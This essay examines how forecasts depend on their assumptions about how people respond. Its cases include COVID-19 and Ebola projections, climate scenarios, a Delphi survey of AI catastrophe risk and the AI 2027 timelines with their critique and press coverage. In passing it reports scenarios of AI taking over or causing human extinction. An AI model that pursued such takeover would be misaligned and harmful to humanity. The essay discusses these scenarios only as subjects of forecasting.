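A later Imperial study estimated that measures in 11 European countries had saved about 3.1 million lives by early May 2020, according to Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) puts the British share at 470,000. These numbers don't settle the matter, because the researchers found them by subtracting the observed deaths from the deaths their own model projected without interventions. If that projection was too high, the estimate of lives saved was too high by the same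 amount.

A separate model from LSHTM, a London school of public health, is better evidence. LSHTM estimated that an epidemic could kill 250,000 to 470,000 people in the UK if no measures were taken. This supports the order of magnitude of Imperial's figure but suggests it was on the high side. The two models could still share a mistake, because they rely on similar early data.

Researchers can also test a projection's inputs one at a time. Imperial's range for the share of infected people who die ran from 0.4% to 1.4%. With the number of infections held fixed, that range alone would put British deaths anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000. Antibody surveys can narrow it by showing how many people have had the virus. Researchers can also run the model with the measures a country actually took, on the dates it took them, and check whether the simulated deaths match the real ones. Countries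 with lighter rules are useful too, although even Sweden, which kept most shops and primary schools open, does not meet the condition that people behave as usual, because Swedes cut their contacts voluntarily.

The defense seems stronger than the charge. More than 160,000 people died in the UK despite repeated lockdowns and a vaccine, so several hundred thousand deaths without either is believable. As a forecast, though, 510,000 would have been bad even on the day it was published, because the researchers did not expect its condition to be met.

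The condition was also easy to state badly. The World Economic Forum (2020) told readers that the "do nothing" chart assumed no interventions or changes in behavior, but called this the worst case. The 510,000 was not the worst case in the report, which gave 550,000 for a slightly more contagious virus.

### The CDC's Ebola estimate

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar experience in September 2014, when Ebola was spreading through West Africa. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015. Many cases were going unreported, so the paper also gave a figure corrected by a factor of 2.5, which was 1.4 million. Both figures assumed no additional interventions and no changes in how communities behaved.

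CDC modeled the Ebola epidemic in a spreadsheet that sorted patients into three groups. A patient at home without isolation infected 0.3 people a day, a patient in a safer community setting 0.03, and a patient in an Ebola treatment unit 0.02. Patients stayed infectious for six days, so they infected 1.8, 0.18 and 0.12 people in total, respectively. In late August 2014, about 10% of Liberian patients were in treatment units and 8% in safer community settings. On these figures, the average patient infected about 1.5 others, and the epidemic grew. CDC published this result together with a second one, in which 70% of patients were in one of the two safer groups, the average dropped to about 0.65 and the epidemic died out.

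Small changes in the growth rate have large effects over several months. The team's data ended on August 28, 145 days before the January date. In that time, cases multiply about 150-fold if they double every 20 days, but only 56-fold if they double every 25 days. Meltzer and colleagues knew this and suggested it might be better to limit such projections to about three months. They also wrote that their higher figures would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the control measures they had promised.

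In January 2015, CDC compared its projections with the cases reported by December 27. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) gives these totals, without correction for unreported cases:

| Country | Projected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

By then, the claim that the projections had failed was two months old. *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014), a news story in *Nature*, had reported that new cases in Liberia seemed to be flattening, contrary to model projections. After January, the International Business Times compared the 1.4 million figure with a CDC count of 22,369.

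Some of the criticism was about method. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, argued that common practices in Ebola modeling caused large errors and, worse, made modelers overconfident. One such practice is fitting a model to the running total of cases, as CDC had done. Each day's total contains all the earlier ones, so an early error carries into every later total, and the totals look like more independent evidence than they are.

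In its *Questions and Answers* (2015), CDC defended the September figures as showing what could happen "if nothing were done", and explained that aid workers had since built treatment units, handed out home care kits and taught communities how to avoid infection. In September, however, the team had assumed that existing efforts would continue at the same level, with nearly a fifth of Liberian patients already in treatment units or safer community settings. Four months later, the agency described this projection as if it had assumed no response.

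According to CDC's update, weekly cases in Liberia peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before the agency published its projection on September 26. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* reports that cases in Lofa County, the first part of Liberia that Ebola reached, were falling by the end of August. A treatment center there had expanded from 10 beds to 100, and the Liberian government had declared a state of emergency on August 6, closing schools and markets. So the condition had already begun to fail in parts of the country before the figure came out. This supports the claim that people's responses stopped the epidemic, but CDC's warning cannot have caused the turn in Liberia, though it may have helped to raise money and staff later.

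This defense is harder to apply to Sierra Leone. People responded there too, yet the country reported 24% more cases than CDC had projected assuming no change. Some of the error must therefore have come from the model or its data.

*Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* describes a stricter test by a different team, which refitted its model to new data every week. Its "no change" forecasts for Liberia were too high for six weeks running, and so were its "improved" forecasts, which assumed that transmission would fall. Either Liberians cut transmission more than the team had guessed, or the model was wrong in some other way. The case counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

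CDC estimated how many Ebola infections particular measures had prevented in Liberia. Its original model implied about 23,000 reported cases there by October 31, 2014, but there were 6,525. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases, about a seventh of the gap. Community care, safer burials and greater caution presumably account for much of the rest, but Washington and Meltzer used the same CDC model, so they could not show independently that it had been right. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* concludes that no single factor explains Liberia's success, and credits communities' own efforts along with government leadership and foreign aid.

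CDC's projection for Liberia reasonably described what would happen if growth stayed constant, but it was a poor guide to the actual outcome. Most of the shortfall probably came from people changing their behavior. A forecaster in September could have expected some of that change, since frightened people had already begun to act differently.

### "Business as usual" in climate research

Climate scientists have had a longer argument about the label "business as usual". Around 2011, researchers published four standard pathways for greenhouse gases so that different climate models could start from the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra 8.5 watts that each square meter of the Earth would retain in 2100. Its designers assumed no climate policy, a large population, slow progress in energy technology and heavy use of coal. Many later studies and news stories called RCP8.5 "business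 as usual", and readers took this to mean that the world was heading for its roughly 5°C of warming.

In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 misleading. The pathway required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, and policies already in place pointed to warming of around 3°C. They thought scientists could still use RCP8.5 to explore extreme risks, provided they stopped presenting it as the likely outcome.

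Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within 1% of it, and argued that it was still the best match through mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios as low.

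Much of this dispute was about how people were assumed to respond to climate change. RCP8.5 described roughly what would happen if nobody responded and technology developed badly. People who called it business as usual were using it to show what would happen under present policy, and those who based adaptation plans on it alone were treating it as a forecast. Its agreement with emissions up to 2020 could not justify either use, because the pathways differ little in their first years and the dispute was about later years.

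"Present policy" also changes with time. A projection that assumed no climate policy was closer to the truth in 2005 than in 2020, when many governments had passed climate laws and solar power had become cheap. A forecaster who assumes that present policy continues should therefore give the date of the policy.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Report 9 raises a further difficulty because it states that its results had already influenced policy in Britain and elsewhere. A forecast of disaster is self-defeating if it persuades people to prevent the disaster. A forecast can also bring about what it predicts, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. He described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

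Both are cases of performative prediction, in which publishing a prediction changes what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020), a paper on machine learning. They call a prediction stable if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it. For a single probability, let p be the published figure and f(p) the true probability once people have read it and acted. The figure is stable if

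f(p) = p

Suppose an AI accident has a 40% chance of happening if nobody issues a warning, and that for every ten percentage points in the published forecast, companies take enough extra care to lower that chance by six points. If the published forecast is p, the true probability is f(p) = 40% − 0.6p.

| Published probability | True probability after people react |
|---|---|
| 40% | 16% |
| 16% | 30.4% |
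| 30.4% | 21.8% |
| 25% | 25% |

Suppose a forecaster publishes 40%, and this turns out to be far too high. If she corrects it to 16%, companies relax and the new figure is too low. Her further corrections alternate between too high and too low, by smaller amounts each time, until she reaches 25%, the only figure that stays right after publication. If companies reacted more strongly, the errors could grow, and she would never reach the stable figure by correcting her last mistake.

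In some situations, no single published probability can be accurate, because the risk depends on which figure is published. Suppose the government will act only if a forecaster publishes a probability of at least 20%, and that its action would cut the risk from 40% to 5%. The risk would be 5% if she published 20% or more, and 40% if she published anything lower. She can still truthfully publish both conditional probabilities, 40% without government action and 5% with it.

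In other situations, more than one forecast would prove correct once published. If Merton's bank has a 5% chance of failing when depositors stay calm and a 90% chance when they panic, a trusted forecaster could publish either number and be right. She can't choose between them on accuracy alone, but the depositors would be better off if she published 5%. Similarly, a confident forecast that a rival is about to build superintelligence might lead a company to cut its safety testing to stay ahead, and so cause superintelligence to arrive sooner.

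The reactions in these examples are invented. A forecaster of AI catastrophe would have to guess who will read the forecast, whether they will believe it, and whether they can do anything about it. This problem affects only the third response assumption, because a projection that states the response it assumes does not become wrong when people respond differently. That is a good reason to publish projections alongside a forecast. A failed warning can be excused as self-defeating only if people heard it in time and acted on it, and in Liberia the warning came too late.

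### The Delphi study's two scenarios

The MIT study in which experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe also depends on an assumption about how people will respond. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

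The top level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. The experts estimated its probability over five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments keep their existing practices and add no further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
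|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive race to develop AI | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are averages across the experts. With mitigations, the number of risks above 10% falls from 18 to five. The other two of those five are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks still have at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe.

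In this study, business as usual means that present policy continues from where it stood in late 2025. The second scenario is a set of measures that Saeri and colleagues hardly specified. They kept the description short on purpose because they feared that a figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers without meaning much to anyone. They accept that experts may have pictured different policies. One could have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law. The drop from 21.5% to 12% therefore measures how much the experts expected unspecified sensible efforts to help, and a government could not use it to choose a policy.

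Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely each scenario was, so neither column is a forecast. An expert who thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities would put the overall risk of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 17%. But there are other possibilities, such as governments doing much more than the cost-effective minimum or companies abandoning precautions they now take.

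Readers also can't add up the rows to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues warn they did not assess. An AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and catastrophes in different categories would often happen together. For any one person with consistent beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least as high as that of the most likely single risk, but in this study different groups of experts rated different risks.

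The numbers call for some caution. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists in extreme events tend to give those events higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those were for disasters that kill 800 million people, not one million. The team also raised its financial threshold from an initial $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

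*Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the University of Queensland's press release on the study, misstates what the experts assumed. In it, one of the researchers first gives the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI as at least 10% over five years, with no condition. He then gives the result for the 18 risks "if no action is taken". The experts had assumed that existing action would continue. CDC made the same mistake with Ebola when it described a forecast that assumed present policy as one that assumed no response. The error makes the figure sound less alarming than it should, because it implies that today's precautions could still lower the 10% risk, when the experts had already taken them into account.

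### As fast as technically feasible

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear about what they were forecasting. Their published notes implied that their dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. In practice, they had not thought much about such slowdowns, and some of them had explicitly assumed that the dates did not allow for them.

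They decided that all their later forecasts would assume progress as fast as technically feasible. As part of a wider update to their model, they used this assumption to forecast the date of the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The median was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, and January 2030 for Lifland.

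The figure comes close to assuming that nobody will respond by slowing AI down. It may describe faster AI progress than present policy would allow, since some existing rules and company practices already cause delays. A delay to test a model for safety would presumably count as a slowdown, but it is less obvious whether export controls on chips or local opposition to a data center would. The forecasts would be easier to check if the team listed what counts as a slowdown.

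Lifland and colleagues explained that a date on this condition is more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of every possible slowdown. This is sensible, partly because their evidence is about technology, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, and gives them no special knowledge of what Congress or Beijing will do. A government deciding whether to slow AI down also needs to know how long it has if it does not. If the date already allowed for a probable slowdown, the government might decide it had time to wait, and the slowdown would not happen. The condition avoids this problem and also lets two forecasters find out whether they disagree about AI or about politics.

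However, readers cannot get the actual expected date from these forecasts. A student choosing a career or a pension fund choosing investments needs an estimate of when the Automated Coder will arrive that accounts for possible slowdowns. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 at full speed, but also thinks there is a 40% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival by then to 20%. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. Her median arrival date therefore moves from before the end of 2029 to after it once she accounts for a possible slowdown.

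The condition also gives the forecasters a possible excuse. If the Automated Coder has not arrived by 2031, they could blame a slowdown, much as CDC said that Liberians had changed their behavior. The excuse might be true, but outsiders could judge it only if the forecasters had said beforehand what counts as a slowdown and how much delay it would cause.

A risk estimate that combines the full-speed dates with a probability of catastrophe that allows for slowdowns relies on conflicting assumptions. Governments and companies would slow AI down mainly to make it safer, so catastrophe is probably more likely if development continues at full speed.

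The team's reason justifies making the full-speed date its main figure, but not publishing that date alone. Its members have run tabletop exercises on how governments behave and written a long plan for a slowdown, so even a rough estimate from them of how likely a slowdown is would be useful. Readers could combine it with an estimate of the delay to work out an unconditional date.

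## The date in the title of AI 2027

The dates that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 each came with a forecaster's name, a milestone and a condition. Many readers saw the project's most famous date, the 2027 in the title of AI 2027, without any of these, and thought it was the year in which the authors expected AI to take over. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the lead author had postponed the end of the world. He and his colleagues had moved their dates back, but the newspapers misjudged the change by comparing different kinds of date.

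### Mode, median and median settings

Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities, invented for illustration, for when a superhuman coder will arrive. She gives no single year after 2029 more than 10%.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | |

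The forecaster's mode, the single most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, is 2027. Her median, the date by which her cumulative probability reaches 50%, is the end of 2029. She can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also say there is a 75% chance that no superhuman coder will exist by the end of that year. The mode and the median differ because a new technology can arrive decades after the most likely year but only a year or two before it.

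The mode also reveals little about changes of mind. If she moved ten percentage points of probability from 2028 to the 2040s, her median would move into the 2030s, but her mode would still be 2027.

Forecasters often get such a table from a model. They give each uncertain input, or parameter, a range of values, and a computer runs the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The arrival dates from all the runs form the distribution. Setting every parameter to its median and running the model once is quicker, but it can give a noticeably different date.

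For example, suppose a project has two stages, and each independently has an equal chance of taking 1, 2 or 12 months. The median for each stage is 2 months, so a single run with median settings gives 4 months for the project. But there is a 5 in 9 chance that at least one stage takes 12 months, and the median of the nine possible totals is 13 months. A run with median settings leaves out the long delay that will probably occur somewhere in a project with many stages. The two methods would agree if both stages always took the same amount of time.

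### What the authors believed in April 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. They wrote this supplement to AI 2027 with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. To meet their definition, the AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

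AI 2027's timelines forecast uses two models. The time-horizon model extends a trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people work on for about eight hours. It then adds time to close the remaining gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder. Lifland, who trusted this model more, estimated the time needed for each of seven gaps, including 3 months for handling large codebases, 6 months for working without automatic feedback and 5.5 months for problems nobody had thought of. His medians add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, but the model shortens this total to account for AI speeding up the research.

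Each forecaster also gave an all-things-considered forecast. The table shows median dates for the superhuman coder, with 80% ranges in brackets. Each forecaster gives a 10% chance to dates before the range and 10% to dates after it.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
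| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch (three people) | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three final medians are later than the models' medians. Lifland allowed for the possibility that his models were flawed or had left something out, and other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later years. FutureSearch argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a model.

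Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, was not one of the forecasters in this supplement. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Both medians are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches top human experts at cognitive work. Lifland expected AGI a year after the superhuman coder. So 2027 was a median only in some of the models, and none of these forecasters had an overall median that early.

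### Why the story kept 2027

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He led the project, and the authors wanted the story to represent his view rather than a compromise among them. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work on benchmarks and gaps. By then the draft was nearly finished, and the team did not want to rewrite it. The other authors still thought 2027 was plausible and close to the most likely year.

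The 2027 in the title therefore began as a median forecast and was kept as the mode, or most likely year. The mode also depended on the model used. In Lifland's original runs, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model and 2026 in the time-horizon model.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The time-horizon model uses measurements by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour. In early 2025 the best public model had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months.

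Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was about 250 working hours, or a month and a half. Lifland's was ten working years, because he thought METR's tidy tasks were much easier than real work. They also had to guess whether the horizon would keep doubling at the same pace. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 10% chance that each doubling would take 10% more time than the one before, and a 45% chance that each would take 10% less. He and Jurkovic called growth with shrinking doubling times "superexponential".

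These are the times from March 2025 to each threshold, calculated from their median figures before the model adjusts for cost, speed and AI's help with research:

| | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

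Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. With steady doublings, the higher threshold delays the superhuman coder by more than two years, but with shrinking ones it makes a difference of only eight months. If the first doubling takes a time T, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

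If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. The accelerating curve therefore reaches any threshold by then, whereas steady growth would complete only ten doublings in the same time.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of both models and their code. The best-known charge was that the date when this curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks would get there just as soon. Someone had changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which moved the median to 2035 but left the most likely arrival date in mid-2026.

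Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of accelerating growth, because the case for acceleration is stronger for long tasks. That case rests mainly on the intuition that people find it easier to go from one-month projects to two-month projects than from one-day projects to two-day projects. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and far more tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones. Lifland's answer addresses the nanosecond case but doesn't justify the choice of 10%. He and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, and Lifland had already prepared a revised model that treated the 10% as uncertain.

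AI 2027 withdrew another argument for acceleration, that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training than they used to. titotal showed that this counts against acceleration, because shorter delays make a trend based on release dates look faster than the real one. If one model waits seven months for release and its successor waits one, their release dates are six months closer together than the dates when they were ready.

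titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The authors did not examine this part of the critique in their reply. In December 2025, however, they reported a bug in the same part of the code. Halfway to a superhuman coder, in their worked example, AI should have been making algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code used 3.06. The bug affected the benchmarks-and-gaps median by about nine months. The intended formula can never give a speed-up below 1, even for past years, so it would have removed much of the mismatch that titotal noticed.

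For the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the authors had published a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. The simulations instead used each forecaster's own range, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first accused the authors of leaving this out of the write-up, then apologized after finding the ranges in a table, but still thought readers would assume that the model used the curve. The authors agreed that they should have explained their adjustments. They also thought titotal might be right that the model would be better without RE-Bench, which they had included before METR published its time horizons.

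titotal's most embarrassing finding for the authors concerned a graph. Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared versions of a rising curve, which Alexander called AI 2027's prediction, and had plotted new AI models against it. Neither model had produced the curve. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, although the models used 10%. Lifland compared it with simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as it does in the story, and agreed that it did not represent them. He and Kokotajlo apologized. New data points close to the curve had therefore said little about whether the forecast was on track.

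The deepest disagreement was about how much a model should include. METR's trend had only 11 data points, and titotal counted at least nine parameters in the time-horizon model and about five more in the other. Very different curves fit so few points equally well. titotal drew two with three parameters each. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal calculated that METR's simple trend, with no acceleration, would reach Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

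Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it would make a forecast worse, since that amounts to assuming the factor has no effect. They called their model the least bad one and challenged critics to build a better one. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's revised models had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He said that someone who ruled out built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of the model would still get more than 10%.

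That last figure won't persuade a reader who distrusts the rest of the model. But titotal did not show that 2027 was impossible, and declined to offer another date. The critique did show that the forecast came mostly from its authors' judgment, with METR's data as one input, and that much of the write-up made the forecast look more like a measurement than it was. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relied "substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have helped readers in April. Lifland had hesitated to add one because he feared that people would dismiss the work as useless.

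He first wrote that the criticisms would not move the team's overall median much, but later corrected this to say that they plausibly would. By July 2025 his median for AGI was 2033, two years later than his April median, partly because of corrections to the model.

### The postponed doomsday

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model to replace both old ones. Its website displayed predicted dates calculated with every parameter set to Lifland's median. Within days, newspapers reported a later date for the predicted catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the headline "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's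 End".

Other European outlets repeated the Guardian story. In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. TechCentral.ie reported the same revised dates.

The AI Futures Project sorted the mistakes in this coverage into three kinds. It accused the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that the authors were confident AI would reach a milestone such as AGI in 2027, although AI 2027 says several times that they were not. This is a little unfair to the Guardian, at least judging by versions of its article in other languages. Antena 3's version and Dnes.bg's Bulgarian one, *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, both explain that 2027 was a "most likely"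 guess and that some of the team expected it to take longer.

A second mistake was to compare an old mode with a new median. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the most likely year given in 2025 with the result of running the new model with median parameters. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. The forecaster in the invented example could prompt the same story without changing her mind, by giving one reporter her mode, "2027", and another her median, "the end of 2029".

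The same four newspapers also attributed the dates on the website to Kokotajlo, though the site explained in its top left corner that they came from Lifland's settings. Lifland himself did not fully accept the model's dates. His median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about three and a half years. These are substantial revisions, and the newspapers were right that both men now expected AGI later. But a reader who saw 2027 replaced by 2034 would have thought Kokotajlo had moved his date by seven years.

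The articles themselves included the correction. The Independent quoted a post in which Kokotajlo explained that the team's dates were already later than 2027 when AI 2027 was published and had since moved slightly later. Antena 3 and Dnes.bg included the same statement a few paragraphs after comparing 2027 with the early 2030s.

The headlines also wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the destruction of humanity, an error missing from the AI Futures Project's list. Antena 3 and Dnes.bg both report that the new forecast gives no date for it. The only date for extinction came from one of the two endings of AI 2027, where it happens in mid-2030. Dnes.bg kept that date, but Antena 3 and TechCentral.ie repeated it as the mid-2030s, a shift of about five years that no forecaster had made.

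The AI Futures Project accepted some blame for the confusion between modes and medians, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It published a table that lists the modal year, the median and the result with median parameters separately, along with a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. It also changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's and added a paragraph to the foreword of AI 2027 explaining that the authors had never been confident about 2027. The new default makes journalists less likely to attribute Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, but they could still mistake a model's output for a person's forecast.

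### Whether the title misled

Some readers objected to the title long before the newspapers got it wrong. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year in the title when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The commenter argued that a story set in 2029 or 2030 would still have sounded alarmingly soon to the public, and that if 2027 passed quietly, people would conclude that the authors were always wrong and ignore what else they said.

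Lifland replied that a modal year is a fair choice if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about what it means. He estimated that AI 2027 was at about his 80th percentile for speed, which is just inside that range and means he saw about a 20% chance of events moving faster. Another commenter argued that experts should warn people about a serious danger that could arrive sooner than expected, even if it probably won't.

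The same commenter offered a better defense of an early date by comparing the scenario to a work plan. Someone who expects a project to take six months might write out the steps and find that they add up to four months, because the other two are for delays that nobody can place in advance. Similarly, a step-by-step scenario can give each stage a typical length, as a run with median settings does, but it has no natural place for a surprise that delays everything by three years.

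This explains why a detailed scenario tends to finish before its authors' median, but most people who see a title will never read the explanation. The mode is also an unstable basis for a project's name. When Lifland revised the benchmarks-and-gaps model in May 2025, its median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Its modal year went from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028, so a slight further change could have made the title out of date.

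Lifland later conceded much of the criticism and thought it plausible that focusing on 2027 had been a mistake. He wrote that the first release should probably have made the uncertainty about dates clearer, or that the team should have taken the time to move the story later once Kokotajlo's median changed. By his own test, the choice of year was defensible, but the team had not been open enough about what it meant. The title "AI 2028" would have matched Kokotajlo's median, but readers would still have seen one year and no probability.

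## Presenting the figure with its conditions

If AI 2027 had included a probability in its title, readers still would not have known the conditions behind it. Similarly, the invented forecaster puts catastrophe at 20% in one scenario and 7.5% overall, and anyone who sees only one of these numbers cannot tell what it assumes. She could present her view in four main ways.

| Format | What readers learn | What readers lose |
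|---|---|---|
| One dated story | How one event could lead to the next, and who makes the decisions | How likely the story is, and what else could happen |
| Several scenarios without probabilities | Which different futures a plan should survive | Which future deserves the most preparation |
| Probabilities by scenario | How much the danger depends on each condition | How the catastrophe would come about |
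| A full distribution over dates or outcomes | How unsure the forecaster is | How an early arrival would differ from a late one |

### One dated story

A story explains a mechanism better than the other formats do. MIRI praised AI 2027 for focusing on AI that improves itself, while many people get distracted by questions such as whether AI tells better jokes than humans.

Authors can also discover new possibilities by working through events in order. In Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo described a war game in which players asked a superhuman AI to build a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese governments could then make a treaty credible by testing each other's leaders every day. The president also used the device to test loyalty at home, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo's team had not thought of any of this before the game.

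Readers of the finished story have trouble telling which parts its authors would defend. Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, made this complaint about AI 2027 in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She said the authors had done research, but she found it hard to connect particular claims to it. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the work masterful at making things vivid but saw "no serious analysis of alternative scenarios" in it. His criticism is too harsh, since AI 2027 has a second ending and its supplements contain wide ranges of dates, though someone who read only the story would not have seen those ranges.

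Vividness matters because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Explaining an event has a similar effect. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave students a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to use it to explain a later event, such as a suicide or a run for political office. The students then judged that event more likely, even if they had known from the start that the event was hypothetical.

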